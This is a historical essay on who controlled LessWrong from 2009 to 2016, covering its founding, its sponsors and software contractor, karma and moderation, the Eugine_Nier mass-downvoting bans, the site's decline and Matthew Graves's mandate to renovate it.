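# Who ran LessWrong, 2009 to 2018

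## The founding in 2009: Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and Trike Apps

LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, started it in February 2009 while working for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines far more capable than people. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. For some years the site was one of the few public places where people argued about AI safety at length. When readers asked the charity evaluator GiveWell for its view of SIAI, the staff member who replied, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), knew the issue only from LessWrong, from its parent blog Overcoming Bias and from talking to SIAI's president. The site's present operators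 claim much wider influence, though they did so in a 2024 appeal for donations, which gave them a reason to emphasize the site's reach. That appeal, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, says the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI.

"Running" a site like LessWrong can mean five things. The domain holder decides where lesswrong.com leads and can point it at another site. Whoever has the servers and the code decides what the software does and which changes go live. Someone has to find the money, which in LessWrong's early years meant paying for hosting, programmers' time and the salaries of the people who wrote for it. Moderators delete comments and ban users. Editorial direction, the loosest of the five, covers what the site is for, which topics belong there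 and which posts visitors see first. At the founding, Yudkowsky had editorial direction and did most of the moderation, the software firm Trike Apps had the servers and the code, and SIAI paid Yudkowsky's salary.

### Overcoming Bias and the first plan

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. According to a blog post from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), it was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was chief editor. An early snapshot of the blog lists 21 contributors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky came to write most of it.

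According to LessWrong's own account of its history, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people reasoned on SL4, an earlier mailing list about the far future of technology, and went to work on AI safety directly. When that work went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach reasoning skills first and build a culture that would keep producing AI safety researchers after he returned to research. The site's editorial purpose therefore overlapped with its sponsor's mission from the beginning.

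The first public step was "Whither OB?", a post Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias on 17 November 2008. That date comes from GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong's posts, which include Yudkowsky's old Overcoming Bias posts because LessWrong later imported them. Somebody registered lesswrong.com on 10 December. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* takes that date from the public registration record. It remains unclear who the registrant was, though LessWrong's much later team page gives MIRI as the owner.

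Yudkowsky set out the plan on 27 January 2009, in a post called "OB Status Update". Overcoming Bias would gain a more open sister site, "tentatively entitled 'Less Wrong'", where anyone could contribute and readers would vote posts up or down. The chief editors would promote the best posts to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page for both sites. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that a promoted post would have to move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias, along with its comments, because Google penalises duplicate content. He thought one to two weeks of work remained.

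Under this plan Hanson would have kept a good deal of power over the new site, since a LessWrong author could reach the larger audience only with an editor's approval. Yudkowsky presented the decision as a joint one, writing that if readers failed to send in good posts, "we (Robin/Eliezer/Nick) may split off OB again." In the same thread, Hanson treated LessWrong as Yudkowsky's project. He wrote that Yudkowsky was developing a new website, and that he himself would tentatively use an editor's status on both sites to promote some posts from one to the other. How long he did this would depend on whether the posts were good and relevant, which left Overcoming Bias free to drop LessWrong.

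Some readers were doubtful too. One asked how Yudkowsky meant to avoid "the downward drag of democracy". Yudkowsky replied that Hacker News, a link-sharing site with similar voting, seemed to be doing fine, and that LessWrong might copy some of its rules. Another reader pointed out that few people besides Hanson and Yudkowsky were submitting posts to the existing blog, and wondered why a new format would change that. Yudkowsky also joked to a persistent critic that it would be nice to downvote that person's comments instead of deleting them. Voting would let readers do some of the moderation that editors had been doing by hand.

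### The launch, and the split

The one to two weeks became a month. Yudkowsky dated the site's introductory page, "About Less Wrong", 23 February. Just after midnight UTC on 26 February, a Trike programmer, Wes Moore, posted "Image Test". That afternoon Yudkowsky opened a thread for bug reports and feature requests, which eventually drew 674 comments, according to GreaterWrong. With the beta live, readers could register, comment and vote, but only administrators could post, and the old essays were not yet on the site.

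In the beta announcement, preserved in Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky wrote that "further discussion among Robin, Nick, and myself" had changed some of the plans for how the two sites would relate. The three had evidently reconsidered the front-page scheme, though Yudkowsky gave no reasons. On 5 March, Yudkowsky announced on Overcoming Bias (2009) that any user with at least 20 karma (at least 20 upvotes on their comments) could now publish posts on LessWrong. The new link between the sites was much more limited than the front-page scheme. Each site would show the other's five latest posts in a sidebar, and Overcoming Bias readers should not expect regular summaries of activity on LessWrong.

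These dates explain why accounts of the founding differ by a few weeks. The EA Forum, a sister forum for people interested in effective charity, dates it to early March, when posting opened, while LessWrong's own history dates it to February.

Hanson stayed involved at first, contributing "Test Your Rationality" on 1 March and "The Costs of Rationality" two days later, and serving as an administrator. Administrators could temporarily "bless" newcomers who lacked the karma to post. Yudkowsky named Hanson as one of the administrators, but added "by default you should bother me", which is probably the best evidence of how the two divided the work in practice. Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog.

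The split settled who had editorial direction. Promotion continued, but it now meant that LessWrong's editors put a post on LessWrong's own front page, and writers no longer had to go through Hanson's blog to reach the main audience. Bostrom's role is less clear. He took part in the talks over the format and ran the institute whose name appeared on both sites, but no evidence ties him to daily decisions on LessWrong.

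### What the sponsors gave

Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *About Less Wrong*, the site's introductory page, that the site "is brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University", with a disclaimer that neither FHI nor the university necessarily endorsed anything on it. The page named no other sponsor, although histories of the site usually name SIAI. Somebody revised the text after February 2009 (it describes a section of the site that did not exist yet), so the credit may be a little later than the date on the page. One version of the page's successor, LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]*, lists both FHI and SIAI as associated organisations. What FHI contributed besides its name is unknown. The credit may just have been carried over from Overcoming Bias.

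SIAI's contribution is easier to trace and was mostly people. In a fundraising appeal around the start of 2013, the Singularity Institute wrote that it maintained the site "with generous help from Trike Apps" and that its salaried staff had written much of the core content. Yudkowsky was the main staff writer. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, lists his 2009 pay as $95,000. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had counted thirteen months in that year, which works out to about $88,000 for twelve. The review also lists the founding of LessWrong among SIAI's achievements for 2009, along with the completion of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

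Nobody seems to have published a figure for spending on the site itself. The donor's review sorts SIAI's spending into categories such as officers' pay, contracts, travel and programmes, with no separate amount for LessWrong, and ends with a request that the institute itemise its programme costs more closely. An administration page on the LessWrong Wiki from about 2017 still lists MIRI as providing "financial support", but gives no amount.

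SIAI and MIRI had four heads between LessWrong's founding and 2017. Yudkowsky called SIAI "my host organization" in a postscript to the January 2009 announcement and said it was changing leaders.

| Head of SIAI / MIRI | Title | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Emerson | Executive Director | until early 2009 |
| Michael Vassar | President | early 2009 to January 2012 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive Director | November 2011 to mid-2015 |
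| Nate Soares | Executive Director | from mid-2015 |

There is no sign that any of the four directed LessWrong. Muehlhauser came closest, as a writer whose posts had impressed the site enough that in 2011 SIAI asked donors to help pay for hiring him. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled inviting questions about the institute on LessWrong within hours of becoming Executive Director. That is how a prominent user behaves, or an organisation courting its supporters. Soares had a different kind of say, since a reply in *All of Alexandros's Comments + Replies* lists "Nate/Eliezer/MIRI" among the people who would have to agree before anyone new took charge of the site.

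Early evidence suggests that SIAI did not use the site to promote its own cause. Rice's timeline lists, among topics still to cover, a "topic-ban of SIAI/FAI stuff at the start of LW" (FAI stands for "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and benevolent). The site thus excluded its sponsor's main subject for its first weeks, presumably so that a community about rationality could form before arguments about AI took over.

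### Trike Apps and the code

Trike Apps was the software firm of Matthew Fallshaw, who lives in Melbourne and writes on the EA Forum as matt. Fallshaw's profile there describes Trike as the company that "launched and hosted the original LessWrong.com". Staff and users also called the company Tricycle.

Yudkowsky and Trike built LessWrong by adapting the open-source code of Reddit, which already had accounts, threaded comments and voting. Reddit's users at the time mostly posted links, so the new site needed a proper editor for writing essays. Reddit's code also lacked anonymous commenting, which Overcoming Bias had allowed and which Yudkowsky thought important for attracting newcomers.

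LessWrong's code was public, and anyone could copy it, change it and propose the change, but only Trike could put changes on the live site. Laurent Bossavit, a volunteer who used the name Morendil, ran into this limit in 2010 with the "anti-kibitzer", a feature that hides authors' names and comment scores so that readers judge a comment on its content. Trike put an early version live before Bossavit thought it was ready. He then wrote a better one and warned users that he didn't know when Trike would install it. Trike installed it soon afterwards and, at the same time, reversed the way the setting worked.

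The same discussion, under Tricycle's *LessWrong downtime 2010-05-11, and other recent outages and instability* (2010), shows that whoever ran the servers could stop people from joining the site without meaning to. After a run of crashes, Trike moved the site to Amazon's cloud service on 17 May. The new server lacked a small piece of software that the sign-up form needed, so nobody could join LessWrong until a user reported the fault. Trike's staff openly acknowledged the mistakes and wrote that development on the site was not active enough to justify building automated tests.

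By 2012, even programmers willing to help had trouble finding out whom to ask. In *Hacking on LW*, Schwaber (2012) reported emailing Wes Moore, the programmer who had once appeared to lead the work on the site, and getting no reply. Fallshaw prodded Moore and a colleague, David Powell, to answer, and Powell did so the next day. The exchange took place on a mailing list that volunteers had set up.

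It is unclear whether SIAI paid Trike for this work. The institute's phrase "generous help" suggests that Trike donated at least part of it, as does John_Maxwell's post *System Administrator Appreciation Day* (2013), which thanks the firm for "creating & maintaining Less Wrong". But people also thank contractors, and a firm on a small retainer might equally have decided that automated tests were not worth the hours. No contract or invoice has surfaced. The most likely arrangement seems to be a mixture of paid and donated work, mostly donated, but that is a guess. The two organisations grew closer in 2014, when Fallshaw, whose company ran the servers, joined the board of MIRI, the site's sponsor.

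### Karma, Main and Discussion

Karma was a user's running total of upvotes minus downvotes, and it also determined posting permissions. At first the site had a single section for posts, and users needed 20 points to publish in it. In 2010 the site added a second section, Discussion, for topics that were unfinished or did not suit a full post, and the original section became known as Main. Posting in Discussion required only 2 points.

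A vote on a post changed its author's score by ten points in Main and one point in Discussion. A vote on a comment counted for one point in either section. Once a comment fell to -3, the software collapsed it, and most readers would never see it unless they changed their settings.

Editors and moderators had wider powers than voters. Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page. According to Yudkowsky, they looked for new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. Moderators could fix formatting, change tags, and delete spam and off-topic posts. They could also delete the future comments of someone who kept getting downvoted and would not "take the hint". It is unclear who chose the particular numbers, but they were part of the software, so any change had to go through Trike.

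The designers capped each user's downvotes at four times their own karma, so someone who never contributed could not vote anything down. The cap hardly limited established writers. One Main essay with a net ten upvotes earned enough karma for 400 downvotes, and its author could cast them all against one person, as some users later did.

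## Moderation and decline, 2010 to 2016

Readers' votes dealt with most bad posts and comments on the early site. When something seemed too harmful to leave to votes, Yudkowsky decided what to do. In the best-known case, a user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The post suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Such a threat could reach only people who had heard of it, so Yudkowsky regarded the idea itself as a danger to readers and deleted the post.

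There is no sign that Yudkowsky put the question to a vote or to SIAI, or that any written rule called for the deletion. Users who disliked such decisions had nobody to appeal to. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* describes how one of them threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever someone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Seven weeks later Yudkowsky censored a post anyway, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later. Judging by the title, other readers responded with downvotes.

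In Yudkowsky's stated view, ordinary users had a large part in moderation. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, his 2009 essay, argues that online communities die when moderators wait for certainty before they act and when members trust their moderators too little. Because LessWrong's karma system let anyone with enough points help moderate by downvoting, Yudkowsky told readers "you must trust yourselves". Over the next few years, one user downvoted heavily, targeting people instead of individual comments.

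### How one account could punish another

Mass downvoting means downvoting a person's comments in bulk, regardless of their content. In a hypothetical case, a member has written 400 comments over several years with an average score of +2, for a total of 800 karma. If one hostile account downvotes every comment, the member loses 400 karma, half the total. The comments still average +1, so a casual reader would notice nothing wrong, but the member would notice at once and might well conclude that the whole community had turned hostile.

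LessWrong capped a user's downvotes at four times their own karma, but this gave little protection. An attacker with only 100 karma could cast 400 downvotes, including on comments that were years old.

Users complained about downvoting well before anyone acted. RobertLumley reported suspicious downvotes in January 2012. In May 2013 MugaSofer returned after a few days away to find that their karma had fallen from more than 1,200 to -80. LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, an index of posts on the subject, lists two more complaints. In November 2013 ialdabaoth asked whoever was responsible if there was "some way to negotiate peace", and the post drew 283 comments. Another user, gjm, posted about the problem the following February. Only Trike Apps, which held the database, could see who had cast the votes.

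### The ban of Eugine_Nier

Trike finally investigated in June 2014, after a user called Jiro asked it to. Jack, a Trike developer, found that one account had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments, hundreds in total. The next most frequent downvoter's votes on Jiro's comments added up to only -15. Jack reported this to Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, only because Sotala was the moderator who had commented most recently.

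Kaj_Sotala (2014), in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published Jack's message with the names removed and asked other users what to do. Jack had called the matter "a community problem, not a technical one" and left the choice to the moderators. The options ran from asking the suspect for an explanation to banning the account, and Jack could also restore the victim's lost karma. Sotala didn't feel entitled to choose. The ten users with the most karma had once been made moderators so that they could delete spam, and nobody had discussed what else they might do with the power.

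Users who replied to Kaj_Sotala disagreed about what votes were for. Some thought that people had earned their downvotes by contributing and could use them as they liked, in which case the remedy was to lower the cap on downvotes. One suggested halving it to twice a user's karma. Others held that a score was supposed to help readers judge how good a comment was, and that votes cast against a person made it useless for that. A user who had received about ten downvotes a day for months was more than 80% confident that such voting had driven at least a few people away.

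While this discussion went on, Sotala asked Jack for reports on other users who had complained. The same account, Eugine_Nier, was by far the biggest downvoter of six more people. In one case it had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the runner-up. Eugine_Nier was a prolific commenter with outspoken right-wing views on race and gender. According to gjm, most of the targets had argued with Eugine_Nier about such subjects. One critic of the ban said the account had more than 9,000 karma, enough for some 36,000 downvotes.

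Sotala wrote twice to Eugine_Nier, who admitted the downvoting and defended it, saying that karma was failing to keep out weak material and that somebody had to weed out users who were not rational enough. On 3 July Sotala announced a permanent ban. The evidence was strong, since Trike's logs matched the user's own admission.

The authority for the ban was much weaker. Sotala relied on a "rough consensus" in the June thread and on a harassment clause in the site's policy on deleting content, which did not mention votes. Critics complained that a moderator had stretched powers over spam to punish something no rule forbade. One of the targets also argued that the site should have taken away Eugine_Nier's votes instead of banning the user, who had written dozens of insightful comments.

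The ban at first stopped Eugine_Nier from posting but not from voting, because the software let banned users vote until it was patched on 24 July. According to an entry made on the day of the ban in the site's bug tracker on Google Code, moderators still had no tools in the site's interface for handling similar cases. To investigate one, they had to ask Trike to run a report.

Other cases were harder to judge. The user brazil84 also suspected an attack, but the ten users who had downvoted brazil84 most had balances of 150, 74, 55, 36 and so on down to 17. That could mean one or two culprits, or many people who disliked brazil84's comments, and Sotala declined to reverse any votes. MugaSofer's main attacker was someone else, with a balance of 1,625 downvotes. Sotala only warned that person, partly because MugaSofer did not want a ban and partly because there was no evidence of other victims.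 Both decisions seem defensible, but they relied on one volunteer's judgment and set no rule for later moderators.

Three more people soon asked Sotala to investigate. Sotala began to visit LessWrong less often for fear of new requests, and on 17 August asked the community to find someone else. The most popular suggestion in the comment thread was a user called Viliam_Bur, who accepted, and Sotala passed on the moderator powers. Viliam_Bur described the job as that of "a cop, not a lawgiver".

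### The returning accounts

On 12 July 2014, nine days after the ban, an account called Azathoth123 made its first comment. By December at least four people independently suspected that it belonged to Eugine_Nier. Dahlen, who made the case publicly on 7 December, pointed to the accounts' shared political views and habit of exceeding the limit on entries in the site's quotation threads. The best evidence came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. He checked the records of his own blog and found that comments from both accounts came from the same internet address.

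Viliam_Bur had received a private warning months earlier but had not acted on it. Viliam_Bur explained that asking the site's administrators for more evidence was much the same as ignoring the problem, because they took so long to answer, and that the alternative was to ban people on a hunch. Viliam_Bur appealed for a volunteer who knew Python and SQL and could write scripts to analyse the voting records.

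Yudkowsky then stepped in, and did not know how to ban a user either. An attempt to take away Azathoth123's karma failed with an error message that karma awards must be greater than zero. Viliam_Bur pointed out the "Ban" button under each comment, but Yudkowsky found that it removed only the comment. Sotala posted links to the right page, and someone, apparently Yudkowsky, used it to ban the account. Four years after the Roko affair, the founder still had the authority to remove anyone, but he was no longer familiar with the tools for doing it.

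Viliam_Bur gave up the role on 13 January 2015 because of personal commitments, and Nancy Lebovitz, another long-standing user, took over. Her most important case was an account called VoiceofRa, which many users believed to be Eugine_Nier again. Some had been willing to tolerate the account as long as the mass downvoting stopped, but it continued. Trike's support staff gave Lebovitz evidence of more than 800 downvotes against three people, and on 23 December 2015 she banned the account without warning to prevent further downvotes.

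Lebovitz wanted to make spiteful downvoting impossible instead of finding the people who did it. She suggested a limit of five downvotes a week on anything more than a month old. Some users objected that readers should be free to judge old posts, and Lebovitz herself worried that people would find ways around such an exact rule. Another suggestion was modeled on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, where a daily script looked for runs of votes against one person and reversed them. Any of these ideas would have required someone to change LessWrong's code.

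The bans continued on 30 January 2016, when Viliam_Bur, briefly back as a moderator, removed The_Lion and The_Lion2 and wrote that moderators would enforce the original ban "at random moments", since they sometimes got too tired to chase new accounts. A ban on Old_Gold followed soon afterwards. By then bans were so routine that the notice, *moderator action*, appeared as a comment in a general discussion thread, to save writing another post about the same person.

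Bans failed because it was easy to replace a banned account with a new one. The cap on downvotes was supposed to make that harder, but upvoting required no karma. One user had pointed out in June 2014 that a person with five accounts could give every comment by one of them four upvotes from the others. Each such comment would allow sixteen more downvotes.

### Turning off the downvote

In 2016 the attacks became cruder. gjm, who was still a target, recalled that a group of accounts seemed to be keeping everything certain people wrote at a negative score. Many of gjm's comments had a score of -1, with six or seven upvotes from other readers and one more downvote than upvotes.

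On 1 December 2016 Vaniver (2016) announced in *Downvotes temporarily disabled* that nobody could downvote until administrators could see who was voting on comments. Vaniver was Matthew Graves, who was by then trying to renovate the site. One reader asked why downvoting did not require 100 karma. Vaniver answered that the threshold was 10 and would be easy to raise, but that Eugine_Nier might have twenty accounts that already qualified even at 1,000, and nobody could tell without the voting data.

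This measure worked where the bans had failed because it did not depend on identifying anyone. But everyone else also lost their usual way of hiding bad comments, and a comment that deserved -2 might now sit at +1.

The first remedy that held came two and a half years after Trike's first report, and even that was a stopgap. Commenters on the announcement blamed the way the site divided its powers. One observed that no one with a stake in LessWrong had direct access to its database. Viliam, looking through the code again, found functions that took five or seven inputs with unexplained names of one to three letters. A volunteer could spend a weekend working out how the site stored a single number for a user. Trike's staff could have done the work faster, but they did not take part in the community and had more urgent things to do.

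### The decline

According to LessWrong's own history, activity on the site peaked from 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 pageviews a day at the highest point, and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. In December 2015, Graves's *LessWrong 2.0* quoted a count by the user qsz of how many people were still contributing much. Only seven had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days, and 58 points were enough to rank in the top fifteen. A single well-received essay in Main could earn more than that.

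Most of the leading writers had left by then. According to LessWrong, many core members, including Yudkowsky, left around 2013. Alexander published the first post on a new blog, Slate Star Codex, on 13 February of that year. Neither left completely, and both played a part in the Azathoth123 affair, but they published their new writing elsewhere. Muehlhauser also left, though it is harder to say when. Alexander later described most of the remaining users as "unquiet spirits" who had moved in to haunt the site after its founders abandoned it.

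Mass downvoting explains some of this loss, but probably not most of it. One of Eugine_Nier's targets, daenerys, had moved to Facebook partly because of the downvotes, and did not expect to return even after the ban. Another kept visiting but posted much less. Other users told similar stories at LessWrong meetups. But Yudkowsky, Alexander and Muehlhauser are not on Sotala's published list of victims, and they had other good reasons to leave. By 2013, MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on research. Writers with their own blogs no longer had to ask whether a subject belonged on LessWrong.

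### Why nobody stopped it

Oliver Habryka, who led the later rebuilding of the site, argued in September 2017 that people should have expected the decline, because every online forum accumulates problems and nobody at LessWrong had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to fix them. People who might have helped assumed that someone else was about to. Habryka admitted that he had lost months this way, waiting for Arbital, another web project, to solve problems it had never really promised to solve.

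The moderation record strongly supports Habryka's explanation. Sotala had a mandate of sorts but no motivation to continue, Viliam_Bur was willing but could not get the data, and Trike had the data but regarded the decision as somebody else's. The explanation also accounts for why quite simple faults lasted so long, such as the lack of any page where a moderator could look up votes. It accounts less well for the timing of the decline. Trike was already treating the site as a low priority in 2010, and the site had no full-time manager in 2011 either, yet it grew in those years. The explanation was also convenient for Habryka, who was presenting a new team that claimed to have all three of the missing things.

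Alexander gave an eight-point explanation in a 2017 Reddit comment, starting with what people wrote. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy, while the same range of topics from other people read like a random bulletin board. He could also write about strange ideas without sounding like a crank. Most of his imitators seemed either dull or cranky, and the subjects attracted actual cranks. The community began to parody itself, and its accomplished engineers and confused teenagers had little in common. Serious writers became embarrassed to appear beside some of the posts.

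The remaining points concern rules and reputation. The site had a norm against discussing politics, but nobody spelled it out or enforced it well, and Eugine_Nier exploited the moderators' weakness. People were unsure what belonged in Main, so good writers stopped posting there, and newcomers who did not know enough to hesitate took the prominent places. LessWrong eventually got a reputation as a bad place to post, which kept away the people who could have improved it. Alexander thought that most plans for a revival addressed only this last vicious circle and ignored the underlying causes.

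Alexander's account can explain why the decline began when it did, since the writer who had held the site together stopped writing for it. It also fits a 2016 survey that asked former users what would bring them back. Their written answers were overwhelmingly about better content, and far fewer were about improvements to the software. The account does not explain why the faults in the rules lasted so long after people had identified them, since the writer's absence did not prevent anyone from defining Main more clearly or giving moderators a list of votes.

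Habryka accepted much of this but disputed how much depended on Yudkowsky. He argued that new members of any intellectual community say naive things at first, as undergraduates do, and that the site's mistake was to make everyone read them. He also thought several other writers, including Alexander, could write about the same subjects well enough if readers could find their posts among the rest. That may be right, but those writers were all available in 2013, and most had chosen to publish elsewhere. It seems more likely that LessWrong began to shrink because it lost Yudkowsky and the other writers, and kept shrinking for another three years because no one was in charge.

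## Matthew Graves's mandate to renovate the site, 2015 to 2017

Matthew Graves, who posted as Vaniver, had argued on forums as a hobby since he was young, first about Dungeons & Dragons and then on the forum of the webcomic xkcd. A link there to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction led him to LessWrong. According to LessWrong's team page, he studied physics, economics and operations research and worked as a data scientist. MIRI later hired him, but at the end of 2015 he was still living in Austin, Texas.

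### Repair or archive

Many people had complained about the site's decline before Graves published *LessWrong 2.0* in December 2015. Before publishing it, Graves had approached Nate Soares at MIRI and Matthew Fallshaw at Trike, who said they were willing to make changes and pay for them, and he had found a developer willing to work on the code. He had also asked prominent writers why they left. Those who answered were sorry that the site had faded and liked the idea of a coordinated return, and many thought they could have something ready to publish. No writer had much reason to return to an empty site alone, but they might all return if they agreed to do it at the same time.

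Graves was not sure whether to renovate LessWrong. He compared it to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload to a certain height and then falls away. On this view, the site had faded partly because it had already helped MIRI win funding and publicity.

Graves thought LessWrong had only a handful of jobs left, and that other software could do them better. Reddit or an edited online magazine could point people to new writing. Newcomers could learn the basic ideas from a wiki, and a separate directory could list local meetups. On LessWrong's front-page map, he had found that one of the five meetups listed as nearest to Austin was in Brussels. He objected to keeping the old site running alongside these replacements, because years of links still led there and visitors would assume the few remaining users were typical of the whole community.

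He therefore proposed that either someone produce a plan to make LessWrong good at all of these jobs, or its owners close it to new posts and comments and keep it as an archive. He wrote that he leaned heavily towards the archive, and suggested closing the site at the end of December or on 5 March, the anniversary of its opening. Some readers disagreed. One wrote that they valued having everything in one place and probably wouldn't bother with separate sites.

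### The chain of authority

By 3 February 2016 the reaction to the post and some private conversations had changed Graves's mind. In a new post, "Upcoming LW Changes", he said that the site was worth renovating and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallshaw had "empowered" him "as an editor" to see what could be done.

Graves quoted a complaint from Nick Tarleton, a long-standing user, that people who wrote code for LessWrong did not know whether it would be accepted, how that was decided or who decided it. Graves replied that ideally Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallshaw would examine every change, but they were "extremely busy" and he was "only very busy", so they had authorised him to accept or refuse changes on their behalf. He said anyone unsure about an idea should ask him.

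Trike still maintained the site, and one of its developers, not Graves, would decide when an accepted change went live and could reject it as too buggy. Fallshaw had guaranteed a turnaround time for urgent changes, but Graves expected few to be urgent.

This was an improvement on 2012, when a willing programmer had to email Trike's staff and hope for an answer. But the mandate was narrow. Graves could speak for three people on code, but the post did not describe what would happen if they disagreed, and he did not mention the domain. The mandate also came with no budget. He invited programmers who wanted to be paid for a solid block of work to get in touch. When a reader proposed crowdfunding, he answered that he did not yet know how much money the work would need and could cover it himself if the sum was small.

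He had more freedom over editorial plans. He wanted to replace the division between Main and Discussion with tags, so that readers could choose what they saw. For example, a reader could ask for posts with at least 10 karma, adding three points to any post about animal rights and subtracting ten from any about mathematics. Mathematics posts would then appear only if they were exceptional. He also planned to give some users' votes more weight than others and to stop counting the votes of anyone who abused them. One commenter, who was "equal parts hopeful and skeptical", thought that the writing had been the best part of LessWrong and that good writing would save the site even if nothing else changed.

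### What happened to link posts

Graves hoped that link posts would bring back writers who had moved to their own blogs. A link post's title leads to an article on another site, but readers can still discuss the article on LessWrong, so these writers could keep their independence and still reach the old audience. He added the feature to the public list of proposed changes in February 2016 and guessed that it might be easy. It went live on 28 September, about seven months later.

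The work could stall before it reached Graves, because someone had to write the code. Another volunteer later described trying to build a page where administrators could see who had voted on a comment, which the moderators lacked. The virtual machine for testing changes did not work on the volunteer's Mac, and the code had almost no explanatory comments. After four to six hours, the volunteer expected to need another ten to fifteen and gave up. Once a feature was finished, Graves had to approve it, and then a Trike developer had to find time to check and install it. Since link posts were not urgent, Fallshaw's guarantee probably did not cover them.

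It is unclear which of these steps took the longest. In the comments on Graves's announcement, *linkposts now live*, a user thanked James Lamine, Vaniver and Trike Apps, so the feature evidently needed all three. The same user quoted an earlier remark by Graves that he had "pushed for doing things the right way, even if it takes longer". Other users had downvoted that remark until the software hid it.

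Graves also had trouble seeing what happened on the servers. After the launch, several users found they could no longer edit their old posts. Another had been unable to submit anything for months and kept getting an error page with a message that the site's maintainers had been informed. When the user asked whether that was true, someone, apparently Graves, replied, "I'm not actually sure".

Graves closed Main more quickly, but only partly. In February 2016 he stopped ordinary posting there, which sent new posts to Discussion. He explained in *articles in main* that he still needed the section for posts he wanted to send to the site's RSS subscribers. A post in Main that no editor had promoted was "sort of in limbo", and people who read only Discussion could miss even the promoted ones.

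### Salamon's argument, and a question about ownership

In late November 2016, Anna Salamon made a much more ambitious case for reviving the site in a LessWrong post, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016). Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, argued that the world's survival depended on unusually good thinking about AI safety and other subjects, and that her community had a chance of contributing some. To do so, its members had to build on one another's work, which required a place where people answered arguments instead of ignoring them, and a body of posts that everyone could be assumed to have read. LessWrong had once been such a place, and she thought nothing had replaced it.

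Salamon's argument was a good answer to Graves's case for an archive. A directory of links can show people what others have written, but they don't have to reply to it. If she was right, splitting the site's functions among several better tools would lose what mattered most. Her title left open whether the place had to be LessWrong.

Alexandros, a user with experience of managing software products, replied with a list of things that were weighing the site down. The first was Yudkowsky, the founder, who as far as Alexandros knew still owned the site and could veto changes, although he had left without admitting that his experiment had failed. If Yudkowsky wasn't the owner, nobody had made clear who was, and Alexandros wondered whether the three logos in the banner were the owners'. He also couldn't tell who the moderators were or who was working on the site. He thought Trike's part-time attention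 was only slightly better than nothing, though having no team at all would at least invite someone to step in.

This was nearly ten months after Graves had named the people in charge and explained his own role. Alexandros may have missed the post. But if an interested and technically skilled user could miss it, the mandate was not attracting much help.

Alexandros wanted to archive LessWrong and replace it with a site that collected links, run by a "benevolent dictator for life" (BDFL), programmers' half-joking term for the person, often the founder, who has the final say over a project. Ideally, he thought, Yudkowsky would write a post handing over leadership, but he was "not holding [his] breath".

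### How users chose a dictator

Salamon accepted the idea of a dictator and voted for Vaniver, who would have authority to set the community's norms, decide on changes to the site and raise money for it. She wrote that he already had a technical administrator's powers, but she suspected that he was "deferring a lot to other parties who spend little time on LW". She asked others to join her or make a counterproposal.

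About ten people, counting Salamon, supported Graves in the replies. A user called Satvik agreed at once. One person supported Graves only if he got everything he needed, including the database, the code and the logs. Another worried that people were choosing him only because he was well known, and a third had reservations about "the weird 'for life' part". Graves had not yet accepted, partly because he wanted to give people time to suggest someone else. He had considered collecting anonymous nominations, but did not see how anyone could trust the anonymity of a system he had set up. Nobody in the discussion seems to have proposed a serious rival.

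The later team page jokes that someone voted for Vaniver, others said "me too!", and through a "highly unsuspect, democratic process, Vaniver became king". This is fairly accurate about the process, but it omits that Alexandros asked, straight after Salamon's vote, who had the power to appoint a dictator. He suggested that giving Graves the lesswrong.com domain would be a sufficient gesture.

Salamon evidently answered that she could find the relevant people and start conversations with them. She named Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI on one side and Fallshaw on the other, and she liked the idea of including the domain. So even the person who proposed Graves did not think the vote could install him.

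Other users argued about whether LessWrong already had a dictator. Alexandros thought Yudkowsky was one but had lost interest. Lumifer, a frequent commenter, preferred to call him an "absentee owner/founder". ChristianKl, another regular, replied that MIRI owned the site and that Yudkowsky, who had once declined to delete a post for reasons of site politics, had no effective power to ban people. Yudkowsky had helped to remove Azathoth123 two years earlier, so this claim goes too far if it means he lacked the technical means. It is more plausible if it means he did not feel free to ban people.

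The acclamation could give Graves legitimacy, since users who had publicly asked for a dictator would find it harder to object when he changed a norm or shut a section. He would also have less reason to check with people who rarely visited. But the acclamation could not transfer the domain or give him access to Trike's database, and it came with no money.

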